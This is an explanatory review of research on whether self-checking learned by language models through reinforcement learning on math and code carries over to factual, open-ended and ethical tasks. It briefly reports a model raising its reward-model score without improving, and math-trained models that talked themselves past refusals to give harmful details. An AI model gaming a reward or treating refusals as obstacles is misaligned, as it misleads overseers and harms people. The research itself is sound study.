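# Do self-checking habits learned on verifiable tasks transfer to unverifiable ones?

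## What self-checking is, how it is trained and what would count as transfer

Self-checking is when a language model re-examines something it has just written. It is easiest to see in reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of intermediate reasoning (the reasoning trace) before they answer. Their traces contain many phrases such as "wait" and "let me double-check", each followed by a second look at an earlier step. Developers teach this style of reasoning mostly on mathematics and programming, where a computer program can mark the result. People then use the same models for questions of historical fact, essays, and advice about what someone ought to do, where no such program exists. Whether self-checking is still useful there depends partly on how the training works and partly on what one means by a check.

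### Training on answers that a program can mark

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A small example problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(x + 6) = x. Squaring both sides gives x² − x − 6 = 0, which has the roots 3 and −2. Only 3 solves the original equation, since √(−2 + 6) is 2, not −2. So the correct answer is 3, but a careless solver who adds both roots would answer 1.

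In RLVR the model writes several solutions to the same problem. Suppose it writes four:

- Solution A finds both roots, continues with "let me double-check", substitutes each root into the original equation, drops −2 and answers 3.
- Solution B notes at the outset that a square root cannot be negative, keeps only 3 and answers 3. It contains no check.
- Solution C finds both roots, continues with "let me double-check", goes through the algebra again, finds no slip and answers 1.
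- Solution D finds both roots and answers 1 straight away.

A marking program compares each final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The training algorithm then has to decide which solutions to encourage. A common choice, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), grades on a curve. Each solution gets an *advantage*, equal to its reward minus the average reward of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

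A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so A and B get +1 while C and D get −1. If only one of the four were right, it would get about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each, because a rarer success gets a larger advantage. If all four were right or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. The update then makes the text of solutions with positive advantages more probable and the text of those with negative advantages less probable, and it limits how much one step can change the model.

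Solutions A and B receive the same credit although only A contains a check, and C and D receive the same blame although only C "checked". *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula behind this, which applies one advantage to every token (word or piece of a word) in a response. The substitution that saved solution A therefore gets the same reinforcement as any filler phrase beside it. Ordinary RLVR rewards only the answer, so checks that work gain indirectly, by appearing more often in correct solutions over thousands of problems. Any mannerism that happens to accompany correct solutions gains in the same way. The same paper also describes a set-up that rewards the check itself, in which the model sees a question with a finished solution and is rewarded for correctly judging whether the solution is right.

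### The "aha moment"

The claim that RLVR produces self-checking on its own dates from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January of that year. Its researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to continue text, and applied reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked examples of reasoning. Half the reward was for a correct final answer and half was for placing the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and training ran for 10,400 steps. Over training, the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and its responses grew steadily longer.

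Partway through training, a version of DeepSeek's model was working on an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and restarted the derivation. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that the right incentives are enough for a model to develop such strategies on its own. The published excerpt ends before the final answer, so it doesn't show whether restarting corrected anything.

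The paper's other evidence is a count of ten reflective words chosen by three experts. The list includes "wait", "mistake" and "check", but also common words such as "but" and "however". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum response length, and responses promptly got longer, so some of the rise may be due to longer responses.

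*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 competition problems and found "Aha" and "wait" in its output, so the model used these words before any reinforcement learning. They probably came from its training data. According to DeepSeek's supplementary material, the web pages in that data included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and the data contained a good deal of reasoning of this kind.

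In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked how often open models wrote "wait" at different stages of training. They examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs from base models that hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy on a standard set of math problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the 18 runs "wait" stayed below one occurrence per 20,000 tokens. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released every training stage, the word rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during mid-training, when the data began to include reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised it from 4.9 to 12.4, but a different training recipe applied to the same base model did not increase it. None of these runs was as large as DeepSeek's, but the pattern is evidence against the idea that models discover the word because they need it, since they can get much better at math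 without it.

### Habit, skill and calibration

Counting how often a model writes "wait" measures its *checking habit*, the tendency to write steps that re-examine earlier ones, whether or not those steps accomplish anything. *Checking skill* is the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Either can occur without the other. Solution C above shows the habit without the skill, and a model may detect that an answer is wrong without writing about it.

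Kou and colleagues devised a test that measures both the habit of writing "wait" and skill at detecting errors. They gave the model the opening steps of a correct solution, and separately the same steps with one arithmetic error added, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Before OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, it did so after 47.1% of the flawed openings and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model had become more likely to write "wait" after either kind of opening, which is habit, but the gap between the two rates had also widened from 27 to 48 percentage points, which is skill. So reinforcement learning on math can improve error detection in math, or at least the detection of planted arithmetic errors.

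*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. A calibrated model is right about seven times in ten when it reports 70% confidence. A model could be calibrated without correcting any of its mistakes. The basic RLVR reward does not directly train calibration, because a wrong guess and "I don't know" both score 0.

### The four parts of a check

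A check begins with a *trigger*, which is whatever causes the model to look back. The model then applies a *test*, which may lead to the *detection* of an error, and a *revision* may follow. In solution A, the model tested by substitution, detected the mismatch between 2 and −2, and revised its answer by dropping a root. In solution C, the trigger worked just as well, but the test was to reread the algebra, which contained no slip. The mistake was assuming that every root of the squared equation solves the original one, and rereading could not expose it.

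Substitution is a good test because it is independent of the work it tests. The prompt contains the original equation, which holds or fails for −2 regardless of how anyone arrived at that answer. Suppose instead that a model states that two countries signed a minor treaty in 1843, and then writes "let me double-check". The prompt contains nothing to compare the date with, so the model can only recall it again from the same stored associations that supplied it the first time. Ludwig Wittgenstein described a human version of this in section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where someone tries to confirm their memory of a timetable by consulting a mental image of it. He held that justification has to appeal to something independent. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* relates that he compared consulting the image to buying several copies of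 the same newspaper to confirm a headline.

The comparison is a little too pessimistic about checking facts. A model may remember when one of the treaty's signatories died, which would cast doubt on any later date for the treaty. Recognizing a correct date may also be easier than producing it, as it often is for people, but the evidence is mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation that found no advantage for verification over generation on a set of factual questions. Its own experiments with invented facts did find an advantage, but only within a certain range of exposure to the fact during training.

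Moral verdicts raise a similar difficulty. A model that concludes that breaking a promise would be wrong, and then reconsiders, will probably rely on the same dispositions that produced the verdict. Comparing the case with a parallel one may well reveal an inconsistency, but not which of the two verdicts should change.

The test available to a model affects how well it reviews its own answers. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to review their answers without outside help. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, where anyone can test a solution by plugging it in. On that task, review turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of items, compared with up to 13.25% on benchmarks of general reasoning and expert knowledge. Within the reasoning benchmark, accuracy gains also tended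 to be larger on more verifiable subtasks (a rank correlation of 0.65), although the verifiability ratings came from other language models.

A model can detect an error without being able to correct it. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) treats detection and correction as separate probabilities that multiply, and concludes that a model that never learned an obscure fact has a close to zero chance of producing it on a second attempt. Such a model can flag more and more errors without becoming more accurate. (Flagging could still be useful if the model then declined to answer.) Correction without detection also happens. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, recognized only 10% of its wrong math answers as wrong but corrected 29% of them when asked to verify and fix its work, presumably by solving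 the problems again. With a date, answering again would only draw on the same memory as the first attempt.

### When checking raises accuracy

Every check that can repair a wrong answer can also spoil a right one. Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, *d* the chance that a check repairs a wrong answer, and *f* the chance that it spoils a right one. A share 1 − a of the answers start out wrong, and checking rescues a fraction d of them. A share a start out right, and checking loses a fraction f of those. So accuracy changes by

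(1 − a)d − af

A difference of one percentage point in f, the share of right answers that checking makes wrong, can determine whether self-checking raises or lowers accuracy. For example, a model might be right 80% of the time and correct 10% of its wrong answers by checking. If checking also makes 2% of its right answers wrong, accuracy changes by 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.004, a gain of 0.4 percentage points. If it makes 3% wrong, the change is 0.020 − 0.024 = −0.004, a loss of 0.4 points.

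Setting the expression to zero gives the break-even condition

d / f = a / (1 − a)

When a model is 80% accurate, a check must be at least four times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, or it will lower accuracy. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) points out that this ratio rises quickly as models improve, from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%, and that at 95% a check that spoils more than one right answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

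Measured rates fall on both sides of the threshold. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked models to answer questions and then revise their answers in a second pass. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The ratios below are calculated from Zhang's counts.

| Model and task | First accuracy (a) | Repaired (d) | Spoiled (f) | d/f | Break-even ratio | Change in points |
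|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 14.6 | 6.1 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |

The two Llama models both corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5.4% for the larger model. The smaller model still gained 25.5 points, while the larger model's score fell, because the smaller model had so few right answers to lose.

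A net gain is therefore weak evidence of checking skill. A model that discards its answer and tries again, with probability g of being right whatever the first answer was, changes its accuracy by g − a. Its accuracy rises whenever the second attempt is better on average than the first, even though it detects no errors. Something close to this seems to have happened in one of Stav and colleagues' tests, on multiple-choice questions of expert difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5%, which was not statistically significant, and the model abandoned about three quarters of its initially correct answers.

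Gains can also come from formatting. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated revisions that changed a readable answer from revisions that put an answer into a form the marking program could read. In the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable first answers were reasonably common, formatting had a larger effect than changes in content. Llama-3.1-8B's large gain may also come partly from formatting, since 17.4% is a suspiciously low score on grade-school arithmetic.

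### Three kinds of unverifiable task

Developers have concentrated on math and code because answers there are easier to verify. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Hard-to-verify tasks vary widely, and *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects that treating them as one category is "like splitting birds into ravens and non-ravens". For the question of transfer, three kinds need separate treatment because they differ in what an evaluator could find out.

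Some factual questions have a definite answer that the model cannot look up. These questions are unverifiable only for the model. The researcher has the answer key and can measure d, f and calibration exactly as in math.

Open-ended work, such as an essay or a reply in conversation, has no reference answer. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that its quality depends on human preference, which no rule can check. Developers therefore train a *reward model* on a large collection of human preferences and use it to score the whole response. The model being trained can exploit this score. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of a later training stage because it found that longer use led the model to raise its score without getting better.

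People disagree even about what makes an ethical judgment correct. An evaluator can measure how many people agree with a verdict, or whether the model judges equivalent cases the same way, but neither measures correctness unless one already accepts a moral theory on which it does.

Transfer would accordingly look different from one kind of task to the next.

| Task | Habit transfers if | Skill transfers if | Calibration transfers if |
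|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question, no lookup | traces re-examine remembered facts more often | the model doubts its wrong answers more than its right ones | answers given at 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time |
| Open-ended work | drafts contain more second looks | readers who do not know which draft came first prefer the revision | the predicted chance that readers prefer a draft matches how often they do |
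| Ethical judgment | the model reconsiders before its verdict | it catches factual slips, overlooked people and inconsistent verdicts | no measure exists for correctness; forecasts of human agreement are a substitute |

The habit is the easiest of the three to observe and the least informative. If only the habit transferred, we would expect traces to get longer and accuracy to change little, or to fall slightly where f is high enough. Even in mathematics, researchers who have examined written checks find that most checks don't change the answer.

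Ideally, a test of transfer would also compare the same model's answers to the same unverifiable questions before and after RLVR on verifiable tasks alone. Released products rarely allow this. The finished DeepSeek-R1, unlike R1-Zero, also learned from written examples on general topics and from preference rewards, so a check in one of its essays may come from training on essays. The rates d and f have to be measured separately on each task, because the net change in accuracy also depends on how accurate the model was before checking. For example, a model whose checks repair 10% of wrong answers and spoil 2% of right ones gains 0.4 points where it starts at 80%, and 6.4 points on obscure facts where it starts at 30%, with the same checking ability.

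## Experiments that train on math or code and test on other tasks

Several teams have trained models on math or code and then tested them on other tasks. Most measured the quality of the answers without looking at whether the models had checked them, so their results show how far performance transfers but not whether self-checking does.

### From math to conversation

Yin and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. They started each main run from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that had only learned to continue text, and trained it on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm and nearly identical settings. They varied only the source of the prompts and the kind of reward. The prompts were competition math problems, questions from many academic fields, or chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came either from a verifier, as in RLVR, or from a reward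 model that was not given a reference answer.

They tested math on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and conversation on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions. On AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares each of the trained model's responses with one from GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the trained model wins, adjusted for response length.

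| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Math | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Many fields | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Many fields | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Chat training raised the model's MATH500 score by eight points, about as much as math training did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics and nobody marked the model's answers. Math training with a verifier improved conversation less than half as much as chat training did. More verifiable data doesn't seem to close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained on 46 times as many questions from many fields, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

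The reward is only part of the explanation. On math prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 12.7 on the questions from many fields. Responses to competition problems probably differ little in quality apart from their answers.

### How much of the gain is learning to reply

The rise from 4.3 to 29.9 is large, but some of it may have nothing to do with reasoning. A base model can lose these comparisons for other reasons, such as failing to end its responses. On Arena-Hard, another set of chat prompts, about a quarter of the base model's responses ran into the length limit, compared with 3.2% after math training. Narrow training can fix this kind of problem. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that training a base model on a single kind of task, such as writing poems, makes it follow instructions more generally.

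If math training mainly teaches a base model to reply properly, it should help much less when the model can already do so. Yin and colleagues ran the same math training from several starting points:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 before | After math training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4.3 | 29.9 | +25.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 14.2 | 35.6 | +21.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.8 | 23.3 | +2.5 |
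| Qwen3-4B after chat training | 61.2 | 52.2 | −9.0 |

The two base models gained more than 20 points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, gained 2.5, and the model that had already been trained on chat lost 9. Llama's math score rose by only 3.2 points, so there was less improvement to transfer, but chat training raised its AlpacaEval score by 14.3 points. The chat-trained model's loss may be partly peculiar to AlpacaEval, since its Arena-Hard score hardly moved. Most of the 25.6 points therefore probably came from learning to give a complete and relevant reply. One result doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Training the base model to imitate 5,000 ordinary conversations should also have taught it how to reply, but that left it at 2.6.

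The size of the gap also depends on the judge. The scores above come from Qwen2-72B-Instruct. When Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash, the math-trained model won 8.9% of comparisons and the chat-trained model won 21.9%. The order stayed the same, but both scores fell by roughly two thirds. They did not test the base model with Gemini, so the rise from 4.3 can't be checked with that judge. No human readers compared the responses.

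All of these runs used a non-thinking mode, in which the model writes no separate reasoning trace. The median response to a math problem was around 500 tokens both before and after training, which leaves little room for extended checking. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a model with a strong checking habit writes an essay. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that open reasoning models trained mainly on math, which do write long traces, lag behind ordinary instruction-tuned models on open-ended requests such as emails and essay outlines. But the two groups of models differ in more than their math training, so other differences may contribute to the gap.

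### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Many reasoning models are trained with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) instead of RLVR. SFT trains a model to imitate given texts, in this case reasoning traces by a stronger model. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether the two methods differ in how well improvements in math carry over to other tasks. They tested over 20 open models on math, on other reasoning tasks such as science and coding, and on "non-reasoning" tasks such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage.

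To compare models they defined a Transferability Index. For each benchmark they took the relative gain, which is the new score minus the base score, divided by the base score. They averaged these gains within each group of tasks and calculated

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on the other group) / (average relative gain on math)

An index of 50 means that a model's relative improvement on the other group was half its improvement in math, and a negative index means that it got worse on that group. On non-reasoning tasks, all nine listed SFT models had a negative index, while five of the six models trained with reinforcement learning had a positive one. But seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, while all six reinforcement learning models started from base models. This could explain part of the difference, because base models have more to gain from any training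 and instruction-tuned models have more to lose.

Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison, training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 math problems. One copy learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and another learned to imitate reasoning traces in which Qwen3-32B had reached the correct answer.

| Benchmark | Base | Imitation of traces | Reinforcement learning |
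|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both methods worked in math and science. Outside reasoning tasks, imitation lowered scores a lot, while reinforcement learning gave an index of +29.3. CoQA accounts for 88% of that group's total. The base model scored 10.0 on CoQA, so an increase of 18.2 points counts as a relative gain of 182%. Without CoQA the index would be about 5, so reinforcement learning on math mostly left these abilities unchanged. The drop from imitation may also be partly due to marking errors. Each HaluEval question has two possible answers, so a score of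 2.3% suggests that the marking program often couldn't read the response.

In the same experiment, Huan and colleagues asked both trained models for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets, and looked for words that the base model would have ranked differently. They found 158 such words in the output of the model trained by imitation, including "alternatively", "check" and several uses of "wait". The output of the model trained by reinforcement learning had 14, most of them related to the task. So the model trained by imitation, whose instruction following had collapsed, carried its checking habit over to an email. This is only one email, but it shows that the habit can transfer without any benefit.

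The better transfer may come more from *on-policy* training, meaning training on responses that the model itself produced, than from reinforcement learning. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes it to on-policy training, whether the signal comes from rewards or from supervised learning. The amount of training also matters. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the losses after one pass through 20,480 math problems with long traces. When they continued for eight passes, most scores recovered, and instruction following ended at 68.9%, compared with 64.2% for the base model. Huan and colleagues had stopped after one and a half passes, when scores may have been near their lowest.

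### Structured and knowledge-intensive tasks

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, focused on transfer with knowledge-intensive questions in medicine, law and finance, a very different test from following instructions in an email. They contrasted these questions, which need broader knowledge and more interpretation, with math and code, which they call structured because solutions follow fixed logical steps.

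One study first compared 18 open models with their versions before reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the areas covered by a model's reinforcement learning and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere, though the changes elsewhere ranged from −27.9 to +24.3 points. For the models trained only on math, code or both, accuracy rose by 11.08 points on math and 5.82 points on code but fell by 0.27 points on knowledge-intensive questions.

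These models came from different developers with different methods, so Hu and colleagues also trained three of their own: one on math, one on code and one on knowledge-intensive subjects. Each started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and used 40,000 problems. The math-trained model gained 3.13 points on math and lost 1.81 on everything else. Both the math-trained and code-trained models got worse on knowledge-intensive questions.

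The starting model had learned from R1, so it presumably already wrote out checks of its work. The experiment thus tested whether more RLVR helps a model that has the habit, and it did not help on medicine, law or finance. But the result depends on the starting model. When Hu and colleagues repeated the math training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy rose by 6.47 points on math and 1.41 points on other tasks, and both gains were statistically significant. The math gain was again about five points larger than the gain on other tasks.

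The model trained on knowledge-intensive questions improved in math but got worse on knowledge-intensive benchmarks. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning contains the elements of structured reasoning but varies too much between subjects to transfer within its own domain. A simpler possibility is that a model this size doesn't know enough medicine or law. Training would have added little of that knowledge, since they deliberately left out questions of pure recall.

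The split between structured and knowledge-intensive tasks also differs from the split between verifiable and unverifiable ones. All five knowledge-intensive benchmarks have answer keys, and in one of them, TabFact, the model judges whether a statement agrees with a table, so it can check its answer against the table. The benchmarks provide some evidence about factual questions that a model can't look up, but not about essays or moral advice.

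### Rewarding the check itself

*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly trained a model to check its solutions, which ordinary RLVR does not do. The model writes a solution, then a verdict on it, and tries again if the verdict is "incorrect".

To establish this pattern, they built training examples from the model's own attempts at math problems. Each example contained up to three wrong solutions, each followed by a verification concluding that it was wrong, and ended with a correct solution and its verification. They trained the model to reproduce the verifications and the correct solution, but not the wrong ones, so that it wouldn't learn to make mistakes in order to correct them. About 3,100 examples were enough to raise the MATH500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in math, from 51.0% to 81.6%.

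The model then went through reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 more math problems. In one version, the reward depended only on whether the last solution was correct. In the other, each verdict earned +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. Both versions made the model's verdicts on MATH500 more accurate. They also made the model better at fixing wrong answers and less likely to change right ones to wrong ones. These results are evidence that the model gained skill at checking and not just the habit, but they cover only math.

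Ma and colleagues also compared two ways for Qwen2.5-Math-7B to check its answers. When the model solved the problem again, it recognized 56.7% of its wrong first answers and rejected 8.8% of its right ones. When it had to assess the answer without solving the problem again, it recognized 68.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 17.2% of the right ones. A second solution tends to repeat the mistakes of the first, so it is a less independent test.

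They then tested the trained model on four other benchmarks: FOLIO (logical reasoning), CRUXEval (reasoning about code), StrategyQA (questions that require several steps of inference), and the science and engineering part of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. They concluded that self-verifying and self-correcting are "general thinking skills".

| Model | FOLIO | CRUXEval | StrategyQA | MMLU-Pro STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
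| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.9 | 40.8 | 61.1 | 46.0 |
| + examples of checking | 58.1 | 48.0 | 88.7 | 49.8 |
| + reinforcement learning | 61.6 | 50.9 | 90.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 61.6 | 28.0 | 81.2 | 44.7 |

All four benchmarks have answer keys, so they test transfer to new subjects but not to unverifiable tasks. StrategyQA is the closest of the four to answering factual questions without looking anything up, and the gain on it is large.

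The design doesn't separate better checking from better answering. Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which also taught a base model to write orderly solutions and finish with a clear answer. The instruction-tuned version of the same base model (last row of the table), which had no verification training, did as well as the trained model on FOLIO and achieved about two thirds of its gain on StrategyQA. Ma and colleagues measured the accuracy of verdicts only on math. For the other four benchmarks, they report final scores and some worked examples, but not how many wrong answers the checks corrected or how many right answers they spoiled.

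A comparison in their math results comes closer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 58.0% on MATH500 after training on the solutions supplied with the problems, which contain no checks, and 81.6% after training on the examples of checking. But those examples drew on the model's own attempts, so the two training sets also differed in who wrote the solutions. Huan and colleagues found that who wrote the solutions can matter a great deal on its own.

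### Better checking or better answering

A higher score on a new task can come from better first answers, better checks or both. Suppose a model's first answers are right 60% of the time, and its checks repair 10% of the wrong ones and spoil 2% of the right ones. Checking adds 2.8 points, which brings final accuracy to 62.8%. Training then raises the accuracy of first answers to 70% but doesn't change the other two rates. Final accuracy rises 8.8 points to 71.6%, although the model is no better at checking and its checks now add only 1.6 points. On a benchmark that records only final answers, this gain would look the same as one from better checking. With the format of *S²R*, researchers could easily tell the two apart by marking the first solution as well as the last.

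Checking habits can transfer from puzzles to math, but more checking does not always mean more problems solved. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with no math, then tested it on olympiad-level math. Training the model to imitate puzzle traces raised the number of checking steps from 0.1 to 4.0 per math trace, and reinforcement learning on puzzles raised it to 5.6. The share of math problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 23% and then to 29%. Adding a reward for unusual correct solutions raised that share to 36%, with slightly fewer checking steps than under ordinary reinforcement learning.

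*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on single problems. The choice of problem affected which kinds of self-checking words the models wrote across subjects.

Ren and colleagues came closest to running the missing control. They trained models on the same math problems and the same final step-by-step solutions, but deleted the preceding reasoning traces from one version of the data, so any difference between the resulting models must come from the traces. On Qwen3-14B-Base, graduate-level science accuracy reached 63.3% with traces and 48.3% without them, compared with 44.1% before training. On open-ended requests, the version trained without traces did better, with an average score of 2.11 from a reward model, compared with 1.42 for the version trained with traces and 0.53 for the base model. The order was the same on the other two base models they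 tested. If the habits in those traces help with open-ended writing, the benefit was too small to offset the traces' other effects.

The subject of the traces may matter less than the procedure they demonstrate. Ren and colleagues also trained on traces from Countdown, an arithmetic game about combining given numbers to reach a target. These traces contain much backtracking and verification but no science, and training on them still raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on the science questions to 53.0%. On another base model, InternLM2.5-20B, they helped much less than ordinary math solutions without traces. A model probably benefits from a procedure only if it knows enough to apply it.

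Reconsidering can also turn a right first answer into a wrong one. Ren and colleagues' models complied with harmful requests more often after training on math traces. They would start with a warning, find a justification such as "for educational purposes", and then give the harmful details. A rule-based detector found this pattern in 67.3% of responses after training with traces, 31.0% after training without them and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suspect the models had learned to treat a refusal as one more obstacle to work around.

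Deleting a whole trace removes planning, exploration and plain calculation along with the checks, so even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of checking. To isolate it, researchers could train two copies of one base model on the same problems, with correct traces of equal length. One set of traces would contain checks, and the other would replace them with ordinary working, such as a more detailed derivation. Both models would then answer the same factual questions without lookup, once normally and once with checks blocked. If checking causes the transfer, the model trained on checks should do better than the other, and most of its advantage should disappear when it can't check.

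The experiment needs a second model because a model that has learned to rely on checking may write more careless first answers. Blocking checks in that model alone would then make its checks look more valuable than they are. The second model shows how good the first answers could have been.

Researchers can control the amount of checking during training, at least in simple puzzles. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) varied the number of backtracks in training examples, where the reasoning abandons one line and goes back, before applying reinforcement learning. On Countdown, a small Qwen model reached 47.6% after training on examples with one backtrack, 35.2% with none and 29.3% with three. The best number was zero on one kind of puzzle and much higher on Sudoku. If the right amount varies this much among puzzles, an amount that suits math may well be wrong for essays.

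For essays, the same control would need blind comparisons of first drafts with revisions. Researchers can also test judgment separately, by asking models to assess finished answers or by using them as critics during training. A model's judgment doesn't necessarily improve along with its answers. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that during RLVR, models can get worse at assessing a full chain of reasoning even as they get better at recognizing a correct final answer.

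## Whether learning to answer also teaches a model to judge answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that language models often did worse after reviewing their own answers. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a question, look for problems in the answer and answer again, with no outside information about whether the first answer was right. After two rounds of review, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on the math word problems of GSM8K, and GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA are often plausible, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking for a review biased the model toward choosing a different option.

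Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same procedure, but they had used the answer key to stop the model from revising answers that were already right. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on CommonSenseQA this way, but guessing alone would have raised accuracy to 87.9%. Each question has five options, so a model that knows its first answer is wrong can guess twice among the other four and will succeed half the time. The hard part was knowing which answers to leave alone, and the model got that information from the answer key.

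GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came before reasoning models, which often check their work unprompted. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched the solutions of 21 models for phrases such as "let me check". These phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from DeepSeek's R1 family, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second pass can also raise scores now, as it did for three of the four models in the table of Zhang's results above. But more frequent checks and higher scores don't establish that models have become better judges.

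### What a judge adds

Judging its own answers helps a model only if it can recognize a right answer more reliably than it can produce one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the *generation-verification gap*. To measure it, they have a model write and score many answers to each question, and they keep only those with high scores. The gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers.

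For a judge that simply accepts or rejects, let *a* be the accuracy of the answers, *t* the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *u* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

gap = at / (at + (1 − a)u) − a

The fraction is the share of accepted answers that are right. Lu and colleagues call this version *verifier gain*. It estimates how much accuracy would improve if a model kept trying until the judge accepted an answer.

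For example, suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and it accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or about 82%, of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If it accepted 90% of its wrong answers too, the gain would be zero, so a positive gain requires the model to accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

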